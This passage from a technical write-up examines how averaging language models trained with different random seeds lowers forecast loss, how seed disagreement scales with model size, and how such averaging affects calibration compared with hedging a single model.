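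Disagreement also varies widely from token to token. By the end of training, the seeds' predictions largely agreed on frequent tokens and on function words such as "the" and "of", but much less on nouns, verbs and adjectives. On rare tokens, the predictions were further apart than before training. In a sample of tokens, the divergence ranged from 0.013 for the word ending "ptions" to 2.87 for the fragment "LEY", with mid-range values around 0.41.

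These divergences give a rough estimate of the gain from averaging. The squared difference between two independent draws is on average twice their variance, so when seeds differ only slightly, averaging many of them gains about half the mean divergence between two. The gain must therefore also vary widely across tokens, and be almost zero on easy ones.

### Averaging models trained on little data

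Kim and colleagues measured the gain when data is scarce by deliberately training each model on only 200 million tokens of web text. A widely used guideline calls for about 20 tokens per parameter, so their standard model, with 300 million parameters, would normally get 6 billion. To compensate, they went through the data many times and tuned weight decay, which limits overfitting by keeping the weights small. They then averaged the log probabilities, the method that matches log loss, across models that differed only in their seed. For some cases they also fitted curves to the results and projected the loss for an unlimited number of models or for one model of unlimited size.

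| Forecaster | Log loss per token | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| One 300-million-parameter model, best settings | 3.57 | measured |
| One such model, settings retuned for averaging | 3.71 | measured |
| Eight models, retuned settings | 3.32 | measured |
| One model of unlimited size | 3.43 | projected |
| Unlimited 300-million-parameter models, single-model settings | 3.34 | projected |
| Unlimited 300-million-parameter models, retuned settings | 3.27 | projected |
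| Unlimited models, each of unlimited size | 3.17 | projected |

With the settings best for a single model, the loss above the projected limit of 3.34 shrank roughly in proportion to 1/*K*, as the theory predicts. The full gain is 0.23, and averaging three models was enough to bring the loss below 3.43, the projected limit for a single model of any size.

Retuning for averaging means halving the weight decay and doubling the number of passes through the data, so each model overfits more. This raises every seed's loss by 0.14 but makes the seeds disagree more. The seed spread of the eight retuned models is 0.39, but their gain over the best single model is only 0.25, because 0.14 of the spread offsets the loss added by retuning. Whether retuning helps depends on the number of models. If the excess loss falls exactly as 1/*K*, two retuned models have a loss of about 3.49, slightly worse than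 the 3.46 of two ordinary ones, but four retuned models have 3.38 against 3.40.

The projections are less certain than the measurements. When Kim and colleagues refitted the single-model curve with other seeds, its limit moved by at most 0.02, much less than the 0.09 difference between 3.43 and 3.34. They still advise readers to treat all the limits as rough estimates. The least reliable is 3.17, because it comes from fitting a curve to the limits of other curves.

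### Why equally good models can gain from averaging

In the same experiments, overall loss had a standard deviation of only about 0.008 across five seeds. The full gain from averaging is nearly thirty times as large. Averaging can help this much even when the models are almost identical in quality, because the spread in overall loss and the gain from averaging measure different things.

Suppose one seed gives the token that follows a probability of 0.8 at one place in a text and 0.2 at another, and a second seed does the reverse. Each seed has a mean log loss of 0.916. Averaging their probabilities gives 0.5 at both places, for a mean loss of 0.693. Averaging therefore lowers the mean loss by 0.223, even though the standard deviation of the seeds' mean losses is zero.

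Overall loss averages a seed's results across tokens, so chance variations in either direction mostly cancel. The seed spread averages disagreements between seeds, which can't cancel because they are never negative. The test text in these experiments contained about 4 million tokens, so even if the seeds' losses varied independently with a standard deviation of 1 on each token, the overall loss would have a standard deviation of only about 0.0005. Two seeds with the same benchmark score may therefore give different answers to a particular question.

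### Distilling the average into one model

Running an average of eight models takes eight times as much compute as running one. Distillation avoids this by training a new model, the student, to imitate the existing ones, the teachers. Kim and colleagues generated a large amount of text with their eight retuned models, then trained a 300-million-parameter student from scratch on a mixture of this text and the original data. The student's loss was 3.36, compared with 3.57 for the best ordinary model of that size and 3.32 for the eight teachers together. It kept 83% of the gain and did about as well as an average of four models.

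The 83% figure overstates how much the student gained from the other seeds. The same procedure with a single teacher, whose own loss was 3.71, produced a student with a loss of 3.43. That student recovers 0.14 of the 0.25 gain, or 56%, without any forecast averaging. Using eight teachers instead of one lowered the student's loss by a further 0.07. Part of that reduction may come from other differences in the recipe, since the eight-teacher student also trained on three times as much generated text per unit of real text.

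A student can outperform its only teacher, but it needs real data to do so. A student trained only on generated text had a loss of 4.07, far worse than its teacher's. To explain the improvement, Kim and colleagues cite a theory by Allen-Zhu and Li, in which a freshly initialised student learns some features of the data on its own and others from the teacher, and so becomes an implicit average of two seeds. If the theory is right, even a student with one teacher benefits from a kind of seed averaging, but these experiments do not test the theory directly.

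### Seed spread and model size

Most language models are trained on far more data per parameter than those of Kim and colleagues. In *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026) measured the seed spread of such models on web pages collected in August 2026 to limit overlap with the training data. They mainly used log-odds averages and multiplied each measured spread by *K*/(*K* − 1) to estimate the gain from an unlimited number of seeds.

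Only some of the comparisons by Ravanbakhsh and colleagues involve training seeds. Of the 72 ensembles of publicly released models, 28 consist of runs that differ in seed. Another 27 combine reruns from different releases or models with small changes to the training recipe. The remaining 17 combine models with larger differences, such as Qwen2.5 and its successor Qwen3. The largest ensemble, with 671 billion parameters per model, combines two versions of DeepSeek-V3 that share their early training, so it provides little evidence about seeds. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues also trained small models that predict text one character at a time and differ only in seed.

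In every family, the spread falls slowly as models grow, roughly in proportion to *N*^(−*γ*), where *N* is the number of parameters.

| Family of seeds | Parameters | Seeds per size | *γ* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | 14–405 million | 6–10 | 0.138 |
| DataDecide, trained on the C4 dataset | 76 million–1.28 billion | 3 | 0.162 |
| DataDecide, trained on the Dolma dataset | 191 million–1.28 billion | 3 | 0.152 |
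| Delphi | 447 million–9.7 billion | 3 | 0.200 |
| Character models | 0.86–170 million | 2–3 | 0.082 |

A model ten times as large has 37% less seed spread if the exponent is 0.20, but only 17% less if it is 0.08. The exact exponents are uncertain. For Pythia, Ravanbakhsh and colleagues excluded runs whose loss was more than 0.01 above the median for their size. Including those runs raised the exponent from 0.138 to 0.169. The larger Delphi models also trained on much more text than the smaller ones, so their exponent combines the effects of size and data. No family of true seeds in these fits goes beyond 10 billion parameters, which is small by current standards.

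Spread also depends on the text and the amount of context. It fell more slowly with size on tokens that are hard to predict, which fits Fehlauer and colleagues' finding that predictions continue to differ between seeds on rare words. It was higher on specialised material such as chess games, chemical formulas and computer-checked proofs. More context reduced the spread up to a moderate length but made little difference beyond that.

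In the character models, more training data also made little difference to the gain once there were 25 bytes of text per parameter (a byte is roughly one character). The models of Kim and colleagues had only about 3 bytes of distinct text per parameter, which probably explains why they gained so much. Their full gain was 0.23 per token with ordinary settings and 0.44 with retuned ones. For Pythia seeds of similar size, the full gain is about 0.14, but the test texts differ, so the comparison is rough.

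### The error that all seeds share

For the Brier loss, the expected loss of the average of *K* seeds is a constant plus *V*/*K*, and averaging can remove only the *V*/*K* term. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues split log loss in a similar way. Some of the loss is unavoidable, because even a perfect forecaster could not know which word a writer will choose next. The avoidable loss consists of the seed spread and the error that remains after averaging, which reflects everything the seeds have in common, including the limits of their size, training data and learning method.

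The table gives results for several sets of seeds, with losses per byte of text. The last column estimates the share of avoidable loss that averaging over an unlimited number of seeds would remove.

| Seeds averaged | Mean single-seed loss | Loss of log-odds average | Seed spread | Share of avoidable loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, 14 million parameters, 6 seeds | 0.915 | 0.875 | 0.039 | 8.1% |
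| Pythia, 405 million, 8 seeds | 0.588 | 0.562 | 0.026 | 11.7% |
| DataDecide C4, 1.28 billion, 3 seeds | 0.510 | 0.496 | 0.014 | 11.8% |
| Delphi, 447 million, 3 seeds | 0.665 | 0.644 | 0.021 | 9.3% |
| Delphi, 9.7 billion, 3 seeds | 0.446 | 0.435 | 0.011 | 14.4% |

Averaging removes a modest part of the avoidable loss, and the rest comes from error that all the seeds share. The fraction that averaging removes rises with model size, even though the spread between seeds falls, because the shared error falls faster. Its exponent is between 0.17 and 0.33 in the families of true seeds.

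These percentages depend on the unavoidable loss, which nobody knows. The last column assumes 0.334 per byte, the lowest loss any model in the study achieved on this text. In principle, the true value can't be higher than that, and a lower value would make every percentage smaller. If it were below about 0.2, the percentages would no longer rise with model size in every family. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues estimate that it is between 0.26 and 0.33, a range in which the trend holds. Extending their curves to a trillion parameters, a hundred times the size of the largest model they measured with true seeds, gives 13% to 20%, which would leave at least four fifths of the avoidable loss common to all the seeds.

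Disagreement among seeds can still show where models are wrong. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues used a much stronger model as a stand-in for the truth and measured how well the spread among three seeds predicted each forecast's distance from it. For the largest Delphi models, the spread explained 35% of the variation in this distance, compared with 12% for the uncertainty in a single model's own forecast. For the character models, however, the single model's uncertainty predicted the distance better at every size.

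### Several models or one larger one

The compute used to train two models could instead train one that is twice as large. Averaging is better only if the seed spread exceeds the improvement from the larger size. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues made this comparison in two ways. In the first, the single model had as many parameters as the whole ensemble and trained on the same data. In the second, the single model and the ensemble used the same total training compute, so the single model could be somewhat larger than each member and also train on more data.

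Most of the ensembles had a higher loss than the single model. The gap generally narrowed as the models grew, as expected if the spread falls more slowly than the benefit of extra size. If both trends continue, averaging will eventually give the lower loss, but the model size at which this happens is extremely uncertain. For Pythia, with the training data held fixed, averaging two models would become better than using one when each of the two has somewhere between 2.9 trillion and 1,600 trillion parameters. For DataDecide, with equal training compute, the range is 20 billion to 750 billion parameters.

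Whether the average of two models beats a single larger model can depend on what the comparison holds equal. In one measured case, the average of two DataDecide models with 371 million parameters each had a loss of 0.5594. It beat a single model with 759 million parameters trained on the same amount of data, which had a loss of 0.5650. It tied with a model with 598 million parameters that was trained on more data, using almost the same training compute as the pair. Any of the four models may have stopped before the end of its planned training, so these results may not show the best each approach could achieve.

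Abe, Buchanan and colleagues argued in *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?* (2022) that a larger single model can match an ensemble's performance. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues see their scaling laws as evidence against this view. The laws do predict that the view will fail at some size, but most of their direct measurements on ordinary text agree with it. The better counterexamples so far are cases where a larger model has too little to learn from. Kim and colleagues project that no single model trained by their ordinary method on only 200 million tokens would reach a loss below 3.43, but an ensemble of three small models already does. Many of Ravanbakhsh and colleagues' ensembles also beat a single model with the same budget on specialised text such as chess games and folk tunes, where seeds disagree more.

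The distilled student with a loss of 3.36 is a single small model that matches an average of four, but its developers had to train an ensemble first. The claim that a single model can perform as well as an average is therefore easier to defend than the claim that training several seeds is unnecessary.

### Runs that share part of their training

A cheaper way to get several models is to train one for a while, copy it, and continue the copies with the data in different orders. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues tested this with their character models. They branched the training at four points and compared the spread between the original and the copy with the spread between two fully independent runs. The share of the spread lost by branching followed the approximate law

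share lost ≈ 0.857 × (fraction of training shared)^0.445.

Branching halfway through training loses about 63% of the spread between independent runs, and branching with a tenth of the training left loses about 82%. Two runs that share their first half use three quarters as much compute as two independent runs, so a developer gives up about 63% of the gain from averaging to save 25% of the compute. Copies that split off much earlier, after 0.5% of training, kept 90% to 95% of the independent spread in all but the smallest model.

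Kwok and colleagues and Summers and Dinneen differ on how quickly the effect of random disturbances fades, and the law's prediction falls between their findings. A tenth of the way through training, when Summers and Dinneen still saw nearly the full variation, the law predicts a loss of about 31%. But it is only a fit to the range tested. For runs that share all their training, it gives a loss of 86%, when the true figure is 100%. The experiment also had only one original run and one independent run at each size.

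Many developers adjust an existing large model instead of training one from scratch. They often use LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small set of additional ones, called an adapter. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues froze their models after 62.5% of the training and trained pairs of adapters on the remaining data. These pairs had between a quarter and half the spread of pairs of full copies trained from the same point, which had only about 25% to 38% of the spread between independent runs. Larger adapters increased the spread, but even very large ones had less than half the spread of full copies. The adapters also used different optimiser settings, so training fewer weights may not fully explain the difference.

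Ravanbakhsh and colleagues tried to restore the lost disagreement among late copies by rewarding it in training. The reward raised the spread to between 2.3 and 2.7 times its former level. But the individual models' losses rose by 93% to 106% of the added spread, so the averaged forecast hardly changed, a trade-off Wood and colleagues had warned about.

Averaging can still help when models share most of their training. Kim and colleagues continued training Llama 3.2, with 3 billion parameters, on 4 billion tokens of mathematical text. Averaging eight such runs raised the mean accuracy on three mathematics tests from 35.8% to 40.6%. Averaging the models' weights instead, which produces a single model that needs no more compute to run than the original, raised it to 41.3%. When the models were trained separately from scratch, averaging their weights produced a model that scored close to chance,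 probably because the weights were too far apart for their average to work.

### El Niño and news events

Evidence on the Brier loss comes from outside language modelling. *Am I Confused or Is This Confusing?* describes ensembles of 100 networks that differ only in their seeds. Each network is given three months of ocean temperatures, heat content and winds from climate simulations. It then forecasts which of four states, ranging from La Niña to El Niño, the tropical Pacific will be in for each of the next 24 months.

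The ensembles' skill rose with the number of networks and levelled off at about 10 to 20, as the *V*/*K* formula predicts, since 10 networks achieve 90% of the possible reduction in Brier loss and 20 achieve 95%. The full average also did better than every member, which Jensen's inequality doesn't guarantee but which is likely over a long test. Networks trained on a longer period disagreed less, so averaging gained less. When the simulated climate warmed beyond the range in their training data, the individual networks were least reliable and their disagreement grew, so by the Brier identity the gain from averaging grew by the same amount.

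The paper's explanation for the guarantee is that proper losses are convex. This is not true in general, because the spherical loss is proper but not convex. The error does not affect the paper's results for the Brier loss, which is convex.

Published averages of language-model forecasts of real events mostly combine samples, not training seeds. *AIA Forecaster* and *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* both average samples. By the Brier identity, the gain from averaging ten runs in *AIA Forecaster* implies a standard deviation of roughly 0.07 among repeated forecasts for the same question, but that spread comes only from sampling.

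Turtel and colleagues trained several seeds for each of two scoring rules, but they compared the seeds' average losses, which do not show the seed spread. Their seeds also started from the same pretrained model and differed only in the later training for forecasting. If the branching law carries over to such models, these seeds would disagree much less than models trained separately from the start, and averaging them would gain less than averaging fully independent seeds could.

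## Calibration, and whether one model can imitate the average

Averaging seeds lowers the expected loss under convex rules, but it can also worsen calibration. If every seed is calibrated and the seeds sometimes disagree, their average is underconfident, meaning its probabilities lie too close to the base rate (the overall fraction of events that happen). Since the average is less extreme than a typical seed, someone with only one trained model might ask whether to imitate the average by moving the model's forecasts towards the base rate.

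### Why the average is underconfident

Suppose two seeds forecast many events, half of which happen, and every forecast is either 0.2 or 0.8. Both seeds forecast 0.8 for 40% of the events, both forecast 0.2 for another 40%, and they disagree on the remaining 20%. When they disagree, the event happens half the time.

If each seed is calibrated, the event happens on 80% of the questions where that seed says 0.8. The other seed disagrees on a fifth of those questions, and there the event happens only half the time. For the overall rate to be 80%, the event must happen on 87.5% of the questions where both seeds say 0.8, but the average forecast on those questions is only 0.8.

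Ranjan and Gneiting (2010), in *Combining probability forecasts*, proved that any weighted average of distinct calibrated forecasts is uncalibrated if at least two of them have positive weight. Satopää and Ungar (2015), in *Combining and Extremizing Real-Valued Forecasts*, extended the result from probabilities to forecasts of any single number, such as economic growth.

A short proof uses covariance. Let *Y* be 1 if an event happens and 0 if it doesn't, and let *P*ₖ be the forecast of seed *k*, both varying over the questions. Among the questions on which a calibrated seed says *p*, the mean of *Y* is *p*. The mean of *P*ₖ*Y* over all questions therefore equals the mean of *P*ₖ², and the mean of *Y* equals the mean of *P*ₖ. It follows that

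Cov(*P*ₖ, *Y*) = Var(*P*ₖ).

The slope of a regression of outcomes on forecasts is their covariance divided by the variance of the forecasts, so it is 1 for any calibrated forecast.

Now take the average, *P̄*. Its covariance with *Y* is the mean of the seeds' covariances, which is the mean of their variances. Call this *V*. But the variance of *P̄* is smaller than *V* by *D*, the mean squared distance between the seeds and their average, which by the Brier identity is also the gain from averaging. The slope for the average is therefore

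*V* ÷ (*V* − *D*),

which is above 1 unless the seeds always agree. In the example, *V* is 0.09 and *D* is 0.018, so the slope is 1.25. An average forecast of 0.8 is 0.3 above the base rate, and the event's actual frequency is 1.25 times as far above it, at 0.875.

The underconfidence can also be measured exactly in terms of loss. If the true probability is *p*, a forecast of *p* has an expected Brier loss of *p*(1 − *p*). Krüger (2025), in *A Kernel Score Perspective on Forecast Disagreement and the Linear Pool*, proves that if each seed's actual mean loss equals the expected loss calculated from its own forecasts, the average's actual loss is lower than its expected loss by exactly 2*D*. The factor is 2 because disagreement raises the average's expected loss by *D* and lowers its actual loss by *D*. In the example, the average has an expected loss of 0.178 and an actual loss of 0.142, a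 difference of 0.036. The theorem covers the Brier loss and a family of related rules, but not the log loss.

Trained networks show the same effect. *Should Ensemble Members Be Calibrated?* (2021) found, in theory and in experiments, that averaging calibrated networks reduces confidence and leaves the average miscalibrated. In *Am I Confused or Is This Confusing?*, the averaged El Niño forecasts were still well calibrated, but less so than almost every individual network's.

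Overconfident seeds are different. Suppose that all the seeds have the same variance *V*, that any two have correlation *ρ* over the questions, and that regressing outcomes on a single seed gives a slope of *β*, which is below 1 for an overconfident seed. The slope for the average of *K* seeds is then

*β* ÷ (*ρ* + (1 − *ρ*)/*K*).

Averaging raises the slope, so averaging overconfident seeds moves the forecast towards calibration before any overshoot. With *β* = 0.9 and *ρ* = 0.9, the slope of the average approaches 1 as the number of seeds grows.

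### Pushing the average outward

The remedy for an underconfident average is to move it away from the base rate. If the base rate is *b* and the slope is *s*, the corrected forecast is

*b* + *s*(*P̄* − *b*).

In the example, this turns 0.8 into 0.875 and lowers the mean Brier loss from 0.142 to 0.1375. Averaging had already lowered it from 0.160.

Many forecasters make forecasts more extreme by multiplying the log-odds by a number greater than 1, which moves them away from 0.5 rather than the base rate. Satopää and Ungar show how this can go wrong. In a region where it rains on 20% of days, an average forecast of 0.30 means that rain is more likely than usual, so the correction should raise it. Multiplying its log-odds by √3, a factor used in practice, lowers it to 0.19, which is below the base rate. Turtel and colleagues' news questions have a base rate of 28.5%, so the same factor would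 wrongly lower every forecast between 0.285 and 0.5.

If a developer calibrates each network and then averages their forecasts, the averaging undoes some of the calibration. *Uncertainty Quantification and Deep Ensembles* (2020) describes averaging first and then using held-out examples to fit a temperature, a single number that divides the log probabilities. A temperature below 1 makes the forecasts more confident. This kind of correction also removed the underconfidence of the El Niño ensembles.

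How far to push the average away from the base rate depends on why the forecasts differ. Satopää and Ungar distinguish averaging away measurement error from pooling information. If several forecasters each say 0.9 from different evidence, the combined evidence justifies a forecast above 0.9, but their mean and median are both 0.9. Seeds trained on the same data provide little separate evidence to pool. If five seeds are calibrated and have a correlation of 0.9, their average needs a slope of only 1.09, which would move a forecast of 0.80 to 0.83 when the base rate is 0.5. Five calibrated forecasters with a correlation of 0.4 would need a slope of almost 2.

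*AIA Forecaster* adjusted the average of ten runs of one system much more strongly, multiplying its log-odds by √3, which lowered the Brier loss from 0.1140 to 0.1076. For calibrated runs, disagreement alone would justify a factor of √3 only if the correlation between them was about one half, and repeated runs of one system probably agree more closely than that. Most of the improvement therefore probably came from correcting excess caution already present in the individual runs. The technical report notes that the system's probabilities clustered away from 0 and 1.

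In *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026) tested several corrections on a later forecaster, built on GPT-5.1, using questions from prediction markets and public datasets. Platt scaling, the same type of correction as in the earlier result, raised the Brier loss by 1.68%. They list Platt scaling as an alternative to averaging, so the comparison seems to concern single forecasts, whereas the earlier result was for an average. Even so, a factor that helps one system can harm another, so a developer should fit it to outcomes on similar questions.

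### Should a lone model hedge?

Suppose a developer has trained one model and knows that other seeds would have given somewhat different answers. The base rate is 0.5, and each seed's forecasts have a mean of 0.5 and a variance of *V* over the questions. (In the formula for *K* seeds, *V* was the variance between seeds on a single question. That variance is now (1 − *ρ*)*V* on average.) Averaging an unlimited number of seeds would remove the variance between them, which would lower the Brier loss by (1 − *ρ*)*V*. With *ρ* = 0.9 and *V* = 0.04 (a standard deviation of 0.2), this reduction is 0.004.

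The developer can't compute the unlimited average, *M*, but can estimate it from the model's own forecast. Each forecast is *M* plus noise from the seed. Two seeds have only *M* in common, so their covariance, *ρV*, is the variance of *M*. This is also the covariance between *M* and a single forecast, so regressing *M* on the forecast gives a slope of *ρ*. The best linear guess of the average, given an own forecast of *p*, is therefore

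*b* + *ρ*(*p* − *b*).

If the model's own forecast is 0.9, this gives 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.86. Similarly, a student with an unusually high test score probably has a slightly lower usual score, because luck contributed to the result.

Moving from 0.9 to 0.86 brings the forecast closer to the average that the other seeds would have produced. Whether it also lowers the loss depends on what is calibrated. The figures below are derived from the stated assumptions, not measured, with the same rule applied to every question.

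If each seed is calibrated, this adjustment increases the expected loss. When the model's forecast is 0.9, the event happens 90% of the time, so reporting 0.86 adds 0.04², or 0.0016, to the expected loss. The mean increase over all questions is (1 − *ρ*)²*V*, which is 0.0004. The model imitates the average successfully but does worse, because it copies only the average's underconfidence. The average has a lower loss than a single seed because seed noise cancels out, and moving its forecasts toward 0 or 1 would lower its loss further.

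If *M* is calibrated instead, the move helps, provided that seed noise is unrelated to the outcomes. This condition holds over many seeds because a random seed carries no information about the events. The single seed is then overconfident, with a slope of *ρ*, so the rule that best predicts the average is also the best linear correction. It lowers the loss by (1 − *ρ*)²*V*, or 0.0004, which is a tenth of the 0.004 reduction from averaging.

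| Forecast reported | Loss if each seed is calibrated | Loss if the unlimited average is calibrated |
|---|---|---|
| Own forecast | 0.2100 | 0.2180 |
| Own forecast, moved towards 0.5 | 0.2104 | 0.2176 |
| Unlimited average | 0.2060 | 0.2140 |
| Unlimited average, pushed outward by 1/*ρ* | 0.2056 | 0.2144 |

Averaging gains 0.004 in both columns, and adjusting the confidence afterwards makes a difference of only about 0.0004 either way.

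Hedging recovers so little because it treats all forecasts of 0.9 alike. The other seeds might average 0.93 on one such question and 0.79 on another, but a rule that uses only the model's own forecast gives 0.86 both times. Hedging reduces the mean squared distance between the forecast and the unlimited average only from 0.0040 to 0.0036. The hedged forecast is therefore still typically about 0.06 from the average, in a direction that can't be determined from the model's own forecast. The rest of the gain requires the other seeds' forecasts, or something trained on them, such as a model distilled from the average.

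The best linear hedge for a model whose slope is *β* multiplies each forecast's distance from the base rate by *β*. The developer has to estimate *β* from outcomes and can't use the correlation between seeds in its place.

| Slope *β* for the single model | Best report for an own forecast of 0.9 | Change in mean loss from hedging by *ρ* = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0.90 | +0.0004 |
| 0.95 | 0.88 | 0 |
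| 0.90 | 0.86 | −0.0004 |
| 0.60 | 0.74 | −0.0028 |

In the last row, the full correction to 0.74 would lower the mean loss by 0.0064, more than averaging an unlimited number of seeds would. Measured overconfidence is therefore a good reason to hedge, sometimes by a large amount. Variation between seeds doesn't justify hedging by itself, because a calibrated seed's forecasts already account for its own noise.

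### Evidence on whether single models are calibrated

Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, explain how ordinary training could lead a model to allow for noise from its own seed. If a language model is right only 60% of the time when it is 70% confident, lowering its confidence on all such questions would reduce its log loss. They prove that a model is perfectly calibrated, in their sense, exactly when no adjustment of this kind can reduce its loss. They also assume that training on large amounts of text finds any improvement that is easy for the model to learn. Moving every forecast a fixed fraction towards the base rate is one of the easiest adjustments to learn, so if it reduced the loss, training should already have made it.

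The theory applies to base models, which are trained only to predict text. It need not hold for a model trained for many passes over a small dataset, because such a model can fit its training text well and still be overconfident about new text. The theory also assumes that the model can predict, before it starts to answer, how likely it is to give each possible answer.

Nakkiran and colleagues tested these predictions in over 650 experiments on trivia and mathematics questions, with models of 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. They sampled 50 answers to each question, grouped those with the same meaning, and used the share of the largest group as the model's confidence. Nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they answered directly, including the small ones. When they reasoned step by step about mathematics, they became underconfident. The most common answer was almost always right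 but often had only a modest share of the 50.

Ravanbakhsh and colleagues looked for improvements that training had missed. For 45 base models from the Pythia, DataDecide, Qwen and Delphi families, they fitted corrections that used only the model's own forecast, then measured the change in log loss on other texts. One correction, temperature scaling, fits a single number. Another, vector scaling, gives every token its own scale and offset, so it can also move forecasts towards tokens that are common overall. They also tried a small neural network. No correction lowered any model's log loss by as much as 0.34%.

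For some of these models, the loss reductions can be compared with the estimated gain from averaging unlimited seeds on the same texts. The figures are in thousandths of a bit per byte.

| Model | Temperature scaling | Vector scaling | Averaging unlimited seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, 70 million parameters | −0.01 | 3.6 | 61 |
| Pythia, 405 million | 0.10 | 0.9 | 43 |
| DataDecide C4, 1.28 billion | 0.04 | 1.2 | 30 |
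| Delphi, 9.7 billion | −0.00 | 0.9 | 23 |

Vector scaling recovers 2% to 6% of the gain from adding the other seeds, and temperature scaling recovers almost none. As Ravanbakhsh and colleagues point out, a small gain doesn't prove that little miscalibration remains, because a better correction might find more. The figures also don't rule out that the unlimited average is the calibrated forecast. In that case, hedging would recover a share of roughly 1 − *ρ*, which is also only a few per cent if the seeds agree closely. Under either explanation, adjusting the confidence of a single base model would improve its forecasts little.

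Another of their tests separates the two explanations better. They fitted a flexible correction to their small character models and to the log-odds averages of two or three seeds. Whichever is calibrated, the seeds or the average, should gain less from the correction. The average gained more in 22 of the 24 settings. This favours calibrated seeds only weakly, because the differences were less than 0.0004 bits per byte and the covariance proof covers plain averages, not log-odds averages.

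Most people use models that have been trained further to follow instructions and give answers that people prefer. This training does not always reward honest probabilities, and it usually makes models overconfident. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, compared six models before and after this training on multiple-choice questions from 57 subjects. They measured expected calibration error, the average gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy.

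| Model | Calibration error, base | Calibration error, chat version | Brier loss, base | Brier loss, chat version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 70 billion | 5.7% | 10.9% | 0.123 | 0.143 |
| Qwen3, 30 billion | 4.0% | 13.7% | 0.114 | 0.143 |
| Gemma 3, 27 billion | 10.3% | 24.5% | 0.142 | 0.245 |
| Gemma 3, 4 billion | 6.2% | 42.1% | 0.197 | 0.416 |

Across the six models, calibration error rose by an average of 15.8 percentage points, although accuracy improved. Most of the increase came from the training, and the chat format added 2.7 points. The mean Brier loss rose by 0.079, from 0.153 to 0.232. This increase is about twenty times the full gain from seed averaging in the worked example, so the missing seeds of a chat model may be a smaller problem for its developer than the loss of calibration.

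Some of the models' overconfidence depends on whether an answer appears to be their own. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues showed the models the same answers, either as their own earlier reply or as a message from the user, and asked how likely each answer was to be correct. On average, the models were 16 to 27 percentage points more confident when the answer appeared to be their own, depending on how they expressed their confidence.

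Tan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *BaseCal*, found the same loss of calibration on questions that require a written answer. For Olmo 2, whose developers released versions from several stages of training, every later version was less well calibrated than the base model. The loss also depends on the kind of training. In one family of models that Nakkiran and colleagues compared, imitating example answers harmed calibration much less than training on people's preferences between answers. Imitation uses a proper loss, the log loss, unlike preference training. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) adds that most benchmarks give "I don't know" the same zero as a wrong answer, so developers who optimise for benchmark scores reward confident guesses.

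Developers can correct overconfidence once they have measured it. *BAS* (2026) fitted a rising curve from stated confidence to observed accuracy for five language models, using factual questions with known answers. This typically reduced the calibration error from 60–90% to a few per cent, and fairly small sets of questions gave most of the improvement. The correction is only reliable if those questions resemble the ones the model will face later. Tan and colleagues avoid the need for known answers by having the base model judge how likely the chat model's answer is. For an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on trivia questions, this lowered the calibration error from 17% to 3%.

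These tests mostly use questions that already have answers, and forecasters of future events may behave differently. Yuan and colleagues tried James–Stein shrinkage, a standard method that pulls a set of estimates towards a common value, on the GPT-5.1 forecaster. It lowered the Brier loss by 0.88%, while averaging ten runs lowered it by 6.57%. Shrinkage therefore gained about an eighth as much as averaging, which is similar to the ratio in the derivation, although these runs differed in sampling, not in training seed.

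### What resampling can and can't average out

Asking one model the same question many times averages out its sampling noise, but not the deviation that comes from its seed. If, on a given question, the seed deviation has variance *T* and the sampling deviation has variance *S*, averaging *n* answers from one model leaves an expected excess Brier loss of

*T* + *S*/*n*,

compared with averaging unlimited answers from unlimited seeds. Averaging one answer from each of *n* seeds leaves (*T* + *S*)/*n*, which shrinks to zero.

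Suppose *T* is 0.004, as in the worked example, and *S* is 0.005, close to the value that the results of *AIA Forecaster* imply.

| Answers averaged | Excess Brier loss |
|---|---|
| One answer from one seed | 0.0090 |
| Ten answers from one seed | 0.0045 |
| Unlimited answers from one seed | 0.0040 |
| One answer from each of ten seeds | 0.0009 |

Ten answers from one seed remove half of the excess loss, and further answers reduce it very little. The answers also give no estimate of *T*.

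Agreement among samples can therefore be misleading. Tan and colleagues note that it fails as a measure of confidence when a model repeats the same mistake, because the wrong answer then looks certain. Comparing models trained with other seeds would reveal such a mistake only if it came from chance in one training run.

The benefit of resampling also varies between systems. The 6.57% reduction for the GPT-5.1 forecaster came from repeated runs that included news searches, and those searches may have returned different results. *CHAIN* (2026) averaged five independent forecasts from DeepSeek-V3 on eight datasets and found only small improvements in accuracy, calibration, Brier loss and log loss. The paper's method, which uses about the same number of model calls to reason about causes and their timing, did better overall on all four measures.

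How a forecaster uses the samples also affects the loss. In *AIA Forecaster*, the plain mean of ten forecasts had a Brier loss of 0.1140. When a language model read the ten forecasts and chose the best one, the loss was 0.1191, and when it combined them into a new forecast, the loss was 0.1168. The model beat the plain mean only when it identified where the forecasts disagreed and searched for evidence to settle those points, which gave a loss of 0.1125. The search brought in facts that none of the ten forecasts had used, which rereading or resampling them could not have done.

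## Whether to keep a credence known to be a random draw

Suppose a model gives an event a credence of 0.9, and the average over many seeds of the same recipe would be 0.75. By Jensen's inequality, the average does at least as well under the Brier score as the seeds do on average, and this model is one of the seeds. Yet the model would seem to do better by ignoring the average if we calculate expected Brier loss from its own credence, which gives 0.09 for reporting 0.9 and 0.1125 for reporting 0.75.

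### Whose expectation?

The conflict disappears once we specify which probability we use to compute the expectation and what we compare the average with. For example, two seeds might give forecasts of 0.9 and 0.6.

| Probability used for the expectation | Report 0.9 | Report 0.6 | Mean of the two seeds | Report 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9, the first seed's credence | 0.0900 | 0.1800 | 0.1350 | 0.1125 |
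| 0.6, the second seed's credence | 0.3300 | 0.2400 | 0.2850 | 0.2625 |
| 0.75, their average | 0.2100 | 0.2100 | 0.2100 | 0.1875 |

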